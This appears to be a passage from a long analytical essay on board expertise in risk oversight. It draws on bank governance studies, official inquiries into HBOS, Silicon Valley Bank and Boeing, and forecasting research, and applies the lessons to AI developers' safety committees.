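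Banks may have set up committees because they saw trouble coming. To check, the researchers looked instead at banks that already had a committee in 2003, and again found no evidence of lower risk. They then followed banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each bank before and after it created a committee. Risk did not fall, either at banks that had acted early or at those that had waited until the law required it.

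These tests compared banks with and without a committee, regardless of who sat on it. They do not show whether committees with skilled members do better than those without, and with fewer than 100 banks, they could also have missed a small benefit.

### What twenty committee chairs said

In 2017 Tompkins and his co-authors also interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees, 14 at banks and the rest at other financial companies, for an average of more than two hours. Only one had been a chief risk officer, and only one had a certificate in risk management. Fifteen had advanced degrees, most often in business, and five had law degrees. Half had retired, and six of the other ten were chief executives elsewhere. Most were experienced general executives, much like the two members of Anthropic's committee.

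The chairs thought no single background was enough. One contrasted audit, where members apply written rules, with risk, where the job is "to expect the unexpected, to anticipate what's going to come around corners". Another, who chaired a bank's committee, wanted expertise that covered everything the bank did, so that somebody would understand derivatives when staff talked about trading them. A third valued experience running a bank and experience running any company, and said an outside expert in information technology was very useful because so much risk lay in IT.

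So these chairs wanted both technical knowledge and risk competence on the committee, and expected different people to provide them. The researchers do not report asking whether the trader and the general executive each needed a basic understanding of the other's subject.

All 19 chairs who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer. Some also spoke to more junior staff. One distrusted reports in which every item was marked green, and wanted to meet the people who compiled them and judge whom the chief risk officer had hired. Another asked people at different levels the same question to see whether their answers matched. A director without much technical knowledge can use either method to find out when something is wrong.

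On a scale of one to five, the chairs rated their confidence that they were discussing the right issues at 4.5 and that they had the right information at 4.4. They rated the frequency of disagreement with management over risk policy at 1.7, where one meant never. Several explained that managers and chairs sorted out problems before the meeting. That may be true, but a deferential committee would give the same answer. The same doubt applies to the committees at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have announced no refusals.

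The confidence scores aren't evidence of calibration either, because nobody compared the scores with what the chairs had missed. The chairs were also judging their own work, and the researchers had reached 11 of the 20 through personal contacts. One researcher, Williamson, chairs a bank's board, and two others have consulted for the industry, so the researchers may have been inclined to sympathise with the chairs. The interviews are better evidence of how committees work than of how well they do their job.

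At the 14 banks, regulatory matters took up half of the committee's time. Some chairs thought the issues regulators raised mattered anyway, but one complained of having to concentrate on less risky areas. A developer's committee could face the same problem if it spends its meetings checking that the company has followed its own safety framework and has no time left to ask what the framework omits.

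### Counting the two kinds of expertise separately

In March 2023, the month Silicon Valley Bank failed, the index provider MSCI examined the boards of the 74 banks in its world index. It credited directors with industry expertise if they had been executives at a company in the same industry, and with risk-management expertise if they had been executives and their biographies specifically mentioned risk management. About 39% of the banks had no independent director with risk-management expertise, and 18% had none with industry expertise.

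Of the 74 large banks, 29 had no risk expert and 13 had no industry expert. Even if all 13 were among the 29, that leaves 16 banks with at least one independent director who had worked in banking but none who had managed risk. That is more than a fifth of the sample.

Among banks based in Asia and the Pacific, 56% had no independent risk expert, compared with 36% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 30% in the Americas. MSCI's method depends on how a company words its biographies, so a banker who spent 20 years deciding which loans to refuse might not count as a risk expert if her biography didn't mention "risk management". MSCI also did not check whether the banks with risk experts did better.

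### Why the findings seem to clash

The studies look less contradictory once it is clear how much their measures differ.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What happened at banks that had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | Independent directors with any finance background | More risk before the crisis, worse returns during it |
| Hau and Thum | Degrees, finance jobs and management jobs | Smaller losses |
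| Aebi and colleagues | Chief risk officers who report to the board | Better returns and profits |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Mainly the chief risk officer's rank and pay | Smaller crashes in the share price |
| Stulz and colleagues | Whether a risk committee existed | No reduction in risk |

The first two rows conflict directly, partly because the studies compared different kinds of banks. In Germany the biggest contrast was between private banks, with many financiers on their boards, and state-owned banks, with many politicians. Minton and colleagues compared American banks that all had shareholders. Boards of financiers could lose less than boards of politicians even if, among banks run for shareholders, those with more financiers take bigger risks.

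Minton and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their tests using only whether a board had any expert at all. The American data therefore don't support the idea of a threshold, where the first expert prevents blunders and later ones only make the board bolder.

The directors also served different interests. Wishnick argues that a director who works for an American bank's shareholders has a reason to encourage risk, because others bear part of the losses. At a state-owned bank, taxpayers are the owners and also pay for any rescue, so a competent director has less reason to encourage risk.

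Hau and Thum quote a journalist who thought most supervisory board members at the troubled state-owned banks did not understand the new credit products the banks were buying. Knowledge helps a board refuse a bad product, but it can also give the board the confidence to buy more.

Suppose a bank buys €10 billion of risky securities that fall 20% in a crisis, so it loses €2 billion. A more expert board picks securities that fall only 15%. If it also buys €10 billion, it loses €1.5 billion. If its confidence leads it to buy €15 billion, it loses €2.25 billion, more than the less expert board. The expert board chose better securities in both cases, but whether it lost less depended on how much total risk it took, which is a matter of risk competence.

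### Why a correlation proves little here

A bank's reasons for choosing its directors may also affect its losses. In a hypothetical crisis, 100 bold banks each lose 10% of their value and 100 cautious banks each lose 4%, regardless of who their directors are. Sixty of the bold banks have appointed a finance expert because they plan complicated deals, but only 30 of the cautious ones have. The 90 banks with an expert lose 8% on average, and the 110 without one lose about 6.2%. A researcher who couldn't tell bold banks from cautious ones would conclude that experts cause losses.

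The same problem can make expertise look more useful than it is. A cautious, well-run bank may find it easier to recruit distinguished directors and may also lose less money. Hau and colleagues think a causal link is very plausible and ask why successful banks would pay for competent boards that add nothing, though prestige is one possible reason.

The researchers recognised that other factors could explain their results, and they handled this in different ways. Minton and colleagues measured boards before the crisis, so the losses could not have affected who was on them, but they accept that a bank's appetite for risk could explain both its choice of directors and its losses. Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to rule out hidden differences between banks. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture.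 They still found a link between strong controls and smaller crashes, though after a scare a bank might have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that this could not explain the whole link.

They also found that banks hit hard by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls in the following decade and did not strengthen them faster than other banks did. One would expect this if a bank's way of doing business determines both its risks and its controls.

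A law that forces banks to change comes closer to an experiment, because the banks did not choose the change. Stulz and colleagues describe a study by Balasubramanyam, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, who compared banks on either side of $10 billion in assets, the threshold above which the law required a risk committee. A bank with $11 billion in assets should be much like one with $9 billion. The study found no evidence that the requirement reduced swings in the share price. This is some of the best evidence on whether risk committees restrain banks, but it tests the effect of having a committee, not the effect of its members' skills. No government has assigned directors with different skills to comparable banks.

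### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about reporting lines is probably the most useful for AI developers, since it doesn't depend on the risk being financial. A head of safety who can reach the directors only through the chief executive is in the same position as the chief risk officers at the banks that did worse. Directors who follow the committee chairs' example would also talk to the people who ran the tests and compare their answers with the report.

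MSCI's two counts would work for AI developers with some changes. They need changes because, like the Fed's definition, they can miss suitable people, such as university researchers and generals. A developer that rated its directors on both counts would learn whether it had one kind of director and lacked the other, but not whether this made its decisions worse.

Experts on the boards of American banks seem to have encouraged risk, but it is much less clear whether experts on an AI developer's board would do the same. Many people with deep technical knowledge of AI have worked for developers and may own shares in one. But some specialists, such as Paul Christiano, entered the field because they feared the technology, and banking has few such people. The kind of specialists a company appoints may matter more than the number it appoints.

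The incentive problem carries over to AI developers, and the public has less protection from it. A deposit insurer charges the bank and supervises it in return for covering losses, but most people a dangerous model might harm have no such contract with its developer.

These studies don't show how large any effect would be for AI. A 5% difference in share returns during a housing crash doesn't translate into the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon. Bank directors could also draw on decades of records of bad loans, while AI developers' tests for dangerous abilities are a few years old and there is no long series of disasters to check them against.

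No AI developer has a loss record comparable to a bank's. About a dozen companies build the most advanced models, fewer than the 29 banks in the German study, and no single shock has tested them all. Waiting for more data would not help much. If each of twelve developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 30% chance of ten years passing without one (0.99¹²⁰). If one did happen, researchers would have a single failure to compare with eleven companies that might just have been lucky.

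## What inquiries into failures blamed

Researchers who study hundreds of banks know little about each director beyond their past jobs. Investigators in an official inquiry into one failed company can read the board's papers and minutes, question the directors, and find out what managers told the board and whether anybody objected.

British and American authorities have published inquiries into the failures of two banks, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank. A judge and a panel of experts have examined some of the same issues at Boeing, the aircraft maker.

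### HBOS

HBOS was formed in 2001 when Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland, which lent mostly to businesses. It did little complicated trading. In its last years its loans grew by about 10% a year and its customers' deposits by 5%, and it borrowed the difference from financial markets, much of it for three months or less. Lenders in those markets grew nervous in 2007 and almost stopped lending when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Just over two weeks later HBOS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

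The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) published the first full account of HBOS's failure, *An accident waiting to happen*. It estimated that bad loans and investments would have made HBOS insolvent even if its funding had held up. The commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted on the law blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2013).

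Two years later, Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, gave a more specific diagnosis in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). They thought the board was capable but had too few people who knew banking. Twelve non-executive directors, who oversee the managers but don't run the company, served between 2005 and the collapse. Only one of them, John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, had worked in banking operations, and he joined in May 2007. Sir Ron Garrick, a successful industrialist, chaired the committee that oversaw the risks of lending to companies. He described his earlier knowledge of banking as "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities".

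Sir Charles Dunstone, who had made his name selling mobile phones, chaired the equivalent committee for mortgages and other retail business. He told the parliamentary commission that he could use common sense and his business experience to judge what seemed reasonable, but he agreed that a more informed view of the risk controls would have to come from someone else on the board. Most of his colleagues were in the same position, so each director could assume that another was doing the expert checking.

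Risk competence was also scarce at HBOS, though this is partly obscured by the regulators' phrase about a capable board. Of the twelve executive directors who served in the same period, three had substantial experience of lending to companies, all of it in making loans rather than controlling their risk. HBOS had no board risk committee, and three people held the executive post of group risk director in about three years. The first came from sales. Neither she nor the second had worked in risk before, and the third knew little about the risk of borrowers failing to repay.

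When senior risk managers at HBOS objected to the first appointment, an investigation concluded that the risk director didn't need strong technical skills as long as the supporting staff had them. That is a reasonable principle, and most large organisations depend on it, but it no longer applied at HBOS by the end of 2005 because the three most senior and best-qualified people in risk had all left.

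Mack's short time on the HBOS board is the best evidence that more bankers there might have saved the bank. He remembered telling the chairman and the chief executive that he was worried about how much cash the bank could raise, even though it met the regulators' rules. In 2004, before he arrived, the board had let HBOS move most of its emergency reserve from government bonds into securities backed by mortgages and other loans, which paid more but proved hard to sell in the crisis. A former bank treasurer might well have opposed the move. Tony Hobson, who chaired the audit committee, said that with hindsight it would have helped to have Mack there from the start.

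However, some of the warnings required no knowledge of banking. Suppose a bank has lent £150 for every £100 of deposits. If its loans grow by 10% a year and its deposits by 5%, after three years it has lent £200 against £116, and the amount it has to borrow on wholesale markets has risen from £50 to £84. Anyone who has run a company can see that the bank is becoming more dependent on borrowing. The HBOS directors saw this too. Papers for a board meeting in January 2007 listed "over-reliance on wholesale funding" as a serious weakness, but the directors' concern was that it would hold back growth.

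The directors also received a growing list of very large loans to companies with poor credit ratings, while Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, told them that his division's strategy was low-risk. The regulators found no evidence that anyone on the board asked him to explain the discrepancy.

Mack's arrival did not slow HBOS's lending either, which stayed well above plan throughout 2007. One new director could hardly have undone years of property loans in the few months before the markets froze. American banks with more financiers on their boards also did worse in the same crisis, so more bankers on the HBOS board might only have made it lend more confidently. A director who knew banking would probably have helped if appointed by about 2004 and prepared to argue against a strategy that was still producing double-digit profit growth.

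The chairman, Lord Stevenson, said he had looked for such a person, but that top executives of other large banks had conflicts of interest. The regulators answered that he would have found someone sooner if he had looked for people who knew the "nuts and bolts" of banking instead of former bank chiefs. An AI developer that wants a director who understands tests for dangerous capabilities could likewise consider people who have run them, not only famous names in the field.

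### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology start-ups. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers were raising large sums from investors, and it put much of the cash into bonds that would not mature for ten years or more. Deposit insurance covered only about 6% of the deposits of its parent company, SVB Financial Group, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

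These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because newer bonds pay more. At the end of 2022 the group had about $91 billion in bonds that it intended to hold to maturity. On average, their value would fall by roughly 6.2%, or about $5.6 billion, for each percentage point that rates rose. A rise of three points would reduce their value by about $17 billion, slightly more than all the shareholders' equity in the group.

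On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the morning after, when California's regulator closed the bank.

Supervisors criticised SVB's directors nine months before the bank failed, whereas most criticism of failed boards is written afterwards. In a letter dated 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the California regulator told the board that it lacked members with relevant experience of managing risk at a large financial institution, and that this had hindered its oversight. They also said that directors had not challenged managers enough about the risk reports the board received.

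Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had able members. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) names a former partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, a retired head of information technology from the health company Kaiser Permanente, and Mary Miller, a former under secretary of the US Treasury. Miller had also run the bond department at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, so at least one member knew how rising rates affect bonds. But none of the members had direct experience of risk management, according to the *Silicon Valley Bank* briefing by NACD, an American association of company directors, although the Fed requires a risk expert on the committee at banks of that size. The committee also had no chair in 2022.

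SVB's board therefore had some of the technical knowledge it needed and little of the risk competence.

### The vacant post and the missing reports

SVB also had no chief risk officer between April and December 2022. The dates in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* make this gap look less important than newspaper coverage suggested. The bank had a risk officer while it bought the bonds. Supervisors and SVB later concluded that this officer lacked the experience for a bank of its size, and in February the chief executive said he planned to replace the officer. SVB began removing its hedges against rising interest rates in March, before the officer left. Until the replacement arrived, a group of senior risk staff ran the department, many of whom had experience at large banks but were new to SVB.

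The bad decisions therefore began before the vacancy, but the vacancy left fewer people who could reverse them during the months when rates rose fastest.

Even when the post of chief risk officer was filled, the reporting line was weak. The officer formally reported directly to the risk committee, according to Fortune (2023), an arrangement associated with better results in the earlier financial crisis. But the supervisors wrote that the committee had never met privately with the officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the officer's performance. The chief executive also sat on the committee.

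SVB had a limit on how much its long-run value could fall if interest rates moved, and had breached it on and off since 2017. Managers told the board's risk committee about the breaches, but the Fed's reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. The board's own statement of how much risk it would accept used only a measure of income over the next year, and by that measure rising rates appeared to help the bank.

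It is hard to call the directors uninformed, though. By 2023 the risk committee included the board chair and the chairs of all the board's other committees, so the most influential directors were on the list to receive the reports. Banking Dive reports that the committee also more than doubled its meetings in 2022, to 18.

SVB's managers also changed the assumptions behind their risk measurements instead of reducing the risks. In April 2022 they assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which made the interest-rate problem look smaller. Six months later they changed two assumptions in the test of whether SVB could survive a month of heavy withdrawals. That test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion at the end of August, and the changes cut the cash it required by about $13 billion.

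Someone who had managed risk at a large bank would have a good chance of spotting this, because changing a risk model just after a limit is breached is a familiar trick. A safety committee could face the same problem if staff revised a test for dangerous capabilities shortly after an AI model failed it. A revision can be justified, for example if the old questions were faulty, so the committee would want to see the AI model's score on both versions.

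Even an experienced director would have needed to act early. By April 2022 rates were rising and the bonds were losing value, so every remedy cost money, and the announcement of one remedy set off the run. Octus reports that in a later case between SVB's former parent and the deposit insurer, a judge accepted an unrebutted estimate from the insurer's expert that alleged mismanagement by directors and officers had cost the bank at least $4.52 billion on its securities. That is two and a half times the loss that frightened depositors. The insurer had an interest in a high estimate.

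Some people with relevant experience also missed the problems at SVB. The Fed had about 20 people supervising the bank and rated its handling of interest-rate risk satisfactory until the bank failed. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that the supervisors had been assertive about the wrong things, concentrating on governance and compliance while the financial risks grew. The letter about the board's experience gives his argument some support, since it does not mention interest rates. Of the 24 stock analysts who followed the company, 23 still rated the shares "buy" or "hold" a week before the run. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, had been increasing their bets against SVB since April 2022. They had the same public accounts as the analysts but a stronger reason to look for bad news.

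### Boeing

The careers of Boeing's directors suggested that its board had both technical knowledge and risk competence. When a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, Boeing's chairman and chief executive was Dennis Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer. The other directors included David Calhoun, who had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines. Edmund Giambastiani had served on nuclear submarines and become the second most senior officer in the US military. Edward Liddy had run a large insurer, and Lynn Good ran an electricity company with nuclear power stations.

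A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the main claim go ahead. She had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the parties settled before a trial could test them. But the shareholders had obtained many of the board's own documents, which indicated that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial matters. The board had no regular time set aside for safety and no rule about which safety problems managers had to bring to it.

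None of the directors specialized in flight-control software. A director without that expertise could still ask what happens if the sensor is wrong, but would first have to know that the aircraft depends on a single sensor.

The four months between the two crashes were the clearest opportunity for a board to act in any of these cases. According to the shareholders, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not seriously consider grounding it until after the second crash. A committee with its own engineers to consult might have acted before that crash, which killed 157 people. AI developers would face the same kind of decision after a first serious incident with a model that customers were already using.

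In August 2019 Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee, with Giambastiani as chair and Good and Kellner as the other members. All three had been directors when both aircraft crashed, so the new committee added no expertise to the board. Boeing then recruited more specialists as directors. John Richardson, an admiral who had directed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, joined in 2019. David Joyce, another former head of General Electric's engine business, and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and Air Force general, joined in 2021. These three recruits all served on the committee, which made it unusually well qualified.

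On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened it so that others could repair rivets. Because nobody recorded the removal, nobody later checked for the bolts. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly.

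No record of the removal existed, so no report to the committee could have included it, and an admiral or an engine-maker would have known no more about it than anyone else. But the committee could have learned how often workers removed parts without doing the paperwork. The investigators found that this had been a repeated problem, which the Federal Aviation Administration had also failed to make Boeing fix.

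After the crashes, Boeing set up a safety organisation with access to the committee and encouraged employees to report hazards. An expert panel, whose review Congress had ordered in 2020, examined how well this was working and published its findings in February 2024. From surveys, documents and more than 250 interviews, it concluded that senior managers and the rest of the workforce had different ideas of the company's safety culture. Some employees doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation, and directors could not read reports that employees were afraid to write.

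The panel began work before the door plug accident and did not investigate it. One accident can't show that the committee was useless, because nobody knows what the committee prevented, and a factory mistake is a different kind of failure from a design flaw. The accident does show that Boeing could add several qualified people to its board and still leave a dangerous gap in the information that reached them.

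### Four ways for a board to fail

The same bad decision can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Directors may not understand the report, or the report may leave out what matters. They may understand it and have reasons to prefer the risk. Or they may want to object but keep quiet. The table sorts the evidence from the three companies by cause.

| Possible cause | HBOS | Silicon Valley Bank | Boeing before the crashes |
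|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Little knowledge of banking, few risk specialists | Little experience of managing risk at a large bank | No obvious lack on the board |
| Information | Poor data, but the main dangers reached the board | Broken limits reached the risk committee, not the full board | No regular reports on safety |
| Incentive | Growth targets, and performance pay for the chairman | Managers' bonuses tied to short-term earnings and share returns | Pressure to sell and deliver aircraft |
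| Nerve | Little recorded challenge despite warnings | Too little challenge, according to supervisors | Managers' assurances accepted after the first crash |

Incentives are the easiest cause to document because companies record how they pay people. HBOS gave its chairman long-term performance pay and stated in its accounts that it no longer regarded him as independent. It also tied the pay of risk staff in each division to that division's results. At SVB, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, senior managers' pay packages contained no measure of risk. A risk expert on either board would have had to persuade people who stood to lose money by agreeing.

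Courage is the hardest to document. Garrick called the HBOS board by far the best he had ever sat on, and several colleagues remembered free debate. But Benny Higgins, an executive director for less than 18 months, remembered "unwillingness to create dissonance", and Jo Dawson, the first group risk director, said Lord Stevenson sometimes gave his own view of a proposal before inviting questions. The minutes can't settle the disagreement because they mostly summarise the board papers. OpenAI's directors showed courage in 2023 and still lost, so courage is not much use without backing from staff and investors.

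One of these causes can also lead to another. The supervisors wrote that SVB's audit committee had never made clear what reports it needed, and that the reports it received left out bad audit results and plans for overdue repairs. A director who knew what a good audit report contains would have asked for one, so part of SVB's apparent information failure began as a lack of competence. At HBOS, the investor relations team, whose usual job is presenting the company to shareholders, compiled the monthly board papers. So much of the text was in red that it was hard to tell which warnings mattered. Any director could have complained about that, even without banking experience.

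A rough way to separate the effects of directors' competence and information is to imagine changing only one of them. Better-qualified directors reading the same papers would probably have worried more about HBOS's funding gap and SVB's breached limits. They would have made little difference at Boeing, because the papers contained hardly anything about safety. Better papers for the existing directors might have helped Boeing a great deal after the first crash, but HBOS only a little. These are guesses that no inquiry can test.

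### What an inquiry tends to find

Inquiries start from a failure, so they don't count the companies that had the same weakness and survived. In MSCI's count, 39% of large banks had no independent risk expert on their boards. If such boards fail no more often than others, two failed banks picked at random would still both have lacked one about 15% of the time (0.39²). HBOS and SVB weren't picked at random, though. People who write about boards return to them because investigators said so much about their directors.

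Boards with expert members have failed as well. Robert Rubin, a former head of Goldman Sachs and US Treasury secretary, sat on Citigroup's board while the bank built up the mortgage investments that led to its government rescue in 2008.

Hindsight also makes the important warning stand out from the others. HBOS increased its profits by more than 10% in all but one of the years up to 2006, and most stockbrokers admired it. The British regulators recognized the danger of hindsight and wrote that they did not blame managers for failing to predict a global crisis, only for having no plan that could cope with a change in conditions. That is a fairer standard, but investigators still choose what to quote from several hundred pages of board papers, knowing which pages turned out to matter.

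The SVB letter avoids this problem because it predates the failure, but it is still weaker than a prediction. SVB had 31 unresolved criticisms from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, so the supervisors had identified it as badly run. Three months after the letter, they lowered its governance rating but agreed that its safety did not seem to be under threat. They had seen that the board was inexperienced but did not expect that to make the bank fail.

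Inquiries also have a practical reason to blame a board's membership. Directors' careers are on the public record, and nobody can dispute that the head of a phone retailer had not been a banker. Cowardice or greed is much harder to prove, and in Britain the people an inquiry criticises can comment on the relevant passages before publication. Directors have reason to agree, because admitting they lacked expertise is less damaging than admitting they saw a problem and said nothing. Hobson and Dunstone may have been candid, but their answers were also the safest ones available.

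Official reviewers have interests too. The Fed reviewed a bank that it had supervised, and its first finding was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. To its credit, its next two findings were about its own supervisors. The regulators who wrote about HBOS had succeeded the agency that supervised it, and they criticised that agency at length.

If a released model helped somebody make a weapon, investigators at Anthropic could write much the same thing that British regulators wrote about HBOS, that the members of the risk committee were capable people who knew too little about the business. Investigators at OpenAI could borrow from the SVB letter and say, less fairly, that the committee had too little experience in managing risk. Either description would fit the committee as it is today, before anything has gone wrong, and the investigators would still have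 to show that other members, reading the same report, would have stopped the release.

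## What controlled tests show about expert judgement

Researchers can't rerun a board meeting with different directors, but they can ask hundreds of specialists and outsiders the same question about the future, record each answer as a probability, and wait to see what happens. They can then measure how much the specialists' knowledge improved their forecasts.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

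A good score requires both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Researchers can measure the two separately.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from people who studied politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. As Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, each person divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

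*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. The specialists were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Those who most wanted a firm answer to every question were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts about their own subject and to resist admitting mistakes.

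Tetlock's earlier study found that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields who were answering outside their own subject. People often retell this as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups were highly educated, so the comparison gives little evidence of how a person with no relevant education would have done. Tetlock also promised the experts anonymity and held no contest, so he measured their normal performance, which may fall short of their best.

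### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked groups of people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whose borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. Four of the 13 people in the 1988 group and 11 of the 34 in the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons. Nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes.

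The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. The border specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain).

Nearly all of the nuclear specialists' advantage came from discrimination, the ability to tell the countries that would test a bomb from those that wouldn't. They were twice as good at this on the researchers' measure, while both groups were very well calibrated.

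A plausible reason for the difference between the subjects is that a country needs years of industrial work before it can test a bomb, and specialists know what that work looks like. Borders depend more on wars and on the decisions of a few leaders. A risk committee deals with both kinds of question. Whether a model can help somebody make a weapon is a technical question that a specialist can investigate, much like a reactor programme. What people will do with the model after its release is harder for anyone to foresee.

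The researchers had also expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied, because alarm makes their work look important. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less than the others did. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that AI safety specialists must be alarmists.

These results come from a few dozen people who answered in a hurry, usually spending about an hour on the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. A single event could also have changed the result. A nuclear war after 1997 would have erased the specialists' advantage, and an Iranian bomb would have increased it.

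### Forty-five minutes of training

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and 199 questions closed over the two years. Volunteers could revise their forecasts until a question closed, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training.

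The training took about 45 minutes. The more effective version taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. It contained no information about the countries in the questions. Forecasters who had taken it were about 10% more accurate than untrained ones, and the benefit lasted through a season of eight to ten months. The gains were smaller in the last two years of the tournament, at 6% and 7%.

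The organisers later added some political science to the training. In the final year they asked trained forecasters which of the training's principles they had used for each forecast. Those who had looked for comparable past events were more accurate, while using the political principles made no measurable difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the volunteers gained more from learning how to handle probabilities than from a little extra subject knowledge.

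The effect of training on a committee might be smaller than 10%, because a committee works as a group. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the second year, members of trained and untrained teams both averaged 0.16 in the last week of a question, while people working alone averaged 0.24 with training and 0.26 without. Discussion seems to have provided some of the same benefit as training.

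The best 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom the researchers called superforecasters, worked together in the second and averaged 0.07. They came from many fields. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. A director who sees a release report once, a week before the meeting, can't keep revising a judgement in this way.

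Much of the project's success came from combining forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues estimated in 2014 that recruitment, training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that better statistical methods for combining many people's forecasts improved it by another 35%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of head-to-head contests, first credited one result to superforecasters but later attributed it to the project's best method of combining forecasts. Anthropic's risk committee has two members, so it has very few forecasts to combine.

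Even good forecasters can do badly on a single question, so it would be unfair to judge a committee by one outcome. One question in 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best forecasters began at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone.

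### Specialists tested on their own subject

Tetlock's experts and the tournament volunteers predicted politics, which may be unpredictable. The mathematician Roger Cooke tests scientists and engineers on measurable quantities in their own fields.

In his method, an analyst asks each specialist about quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as how much an ice sheet will melt, and about quantities in the same field whose true values are known, or soon will be, but not to the specialist. For each quantity, the specialist gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst then scores the specialist's answers about the known quantities on statistical accuracy (how likely such results would be if the specialist's ranges were sound) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges were). The specialist's weight in the combined answer is the product of the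 two scores, or zero if the accuracy is very poor.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 such studies, with 530 specialists and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the specialists, roughly 400, failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. If all of them had been accurate, about 27 would have failed by chance. The classic way to fail is overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow.

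Specialists on the same panel differed widely in accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the best and worst specialist on each of 33 panels, and the best one's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times higher. The scores are probabilities that shrink very quickly as errors accumulate, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more the best specialist knew. On seven of the panels, even the most accurate specialist failed the test.

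Some of these differences could be luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary panels whose members differed only by luck. If the real differences were also luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some specialists really are better than others at knowing how much they don't know, and the credentials that earned all of them a place on the panel didn't show which ones.

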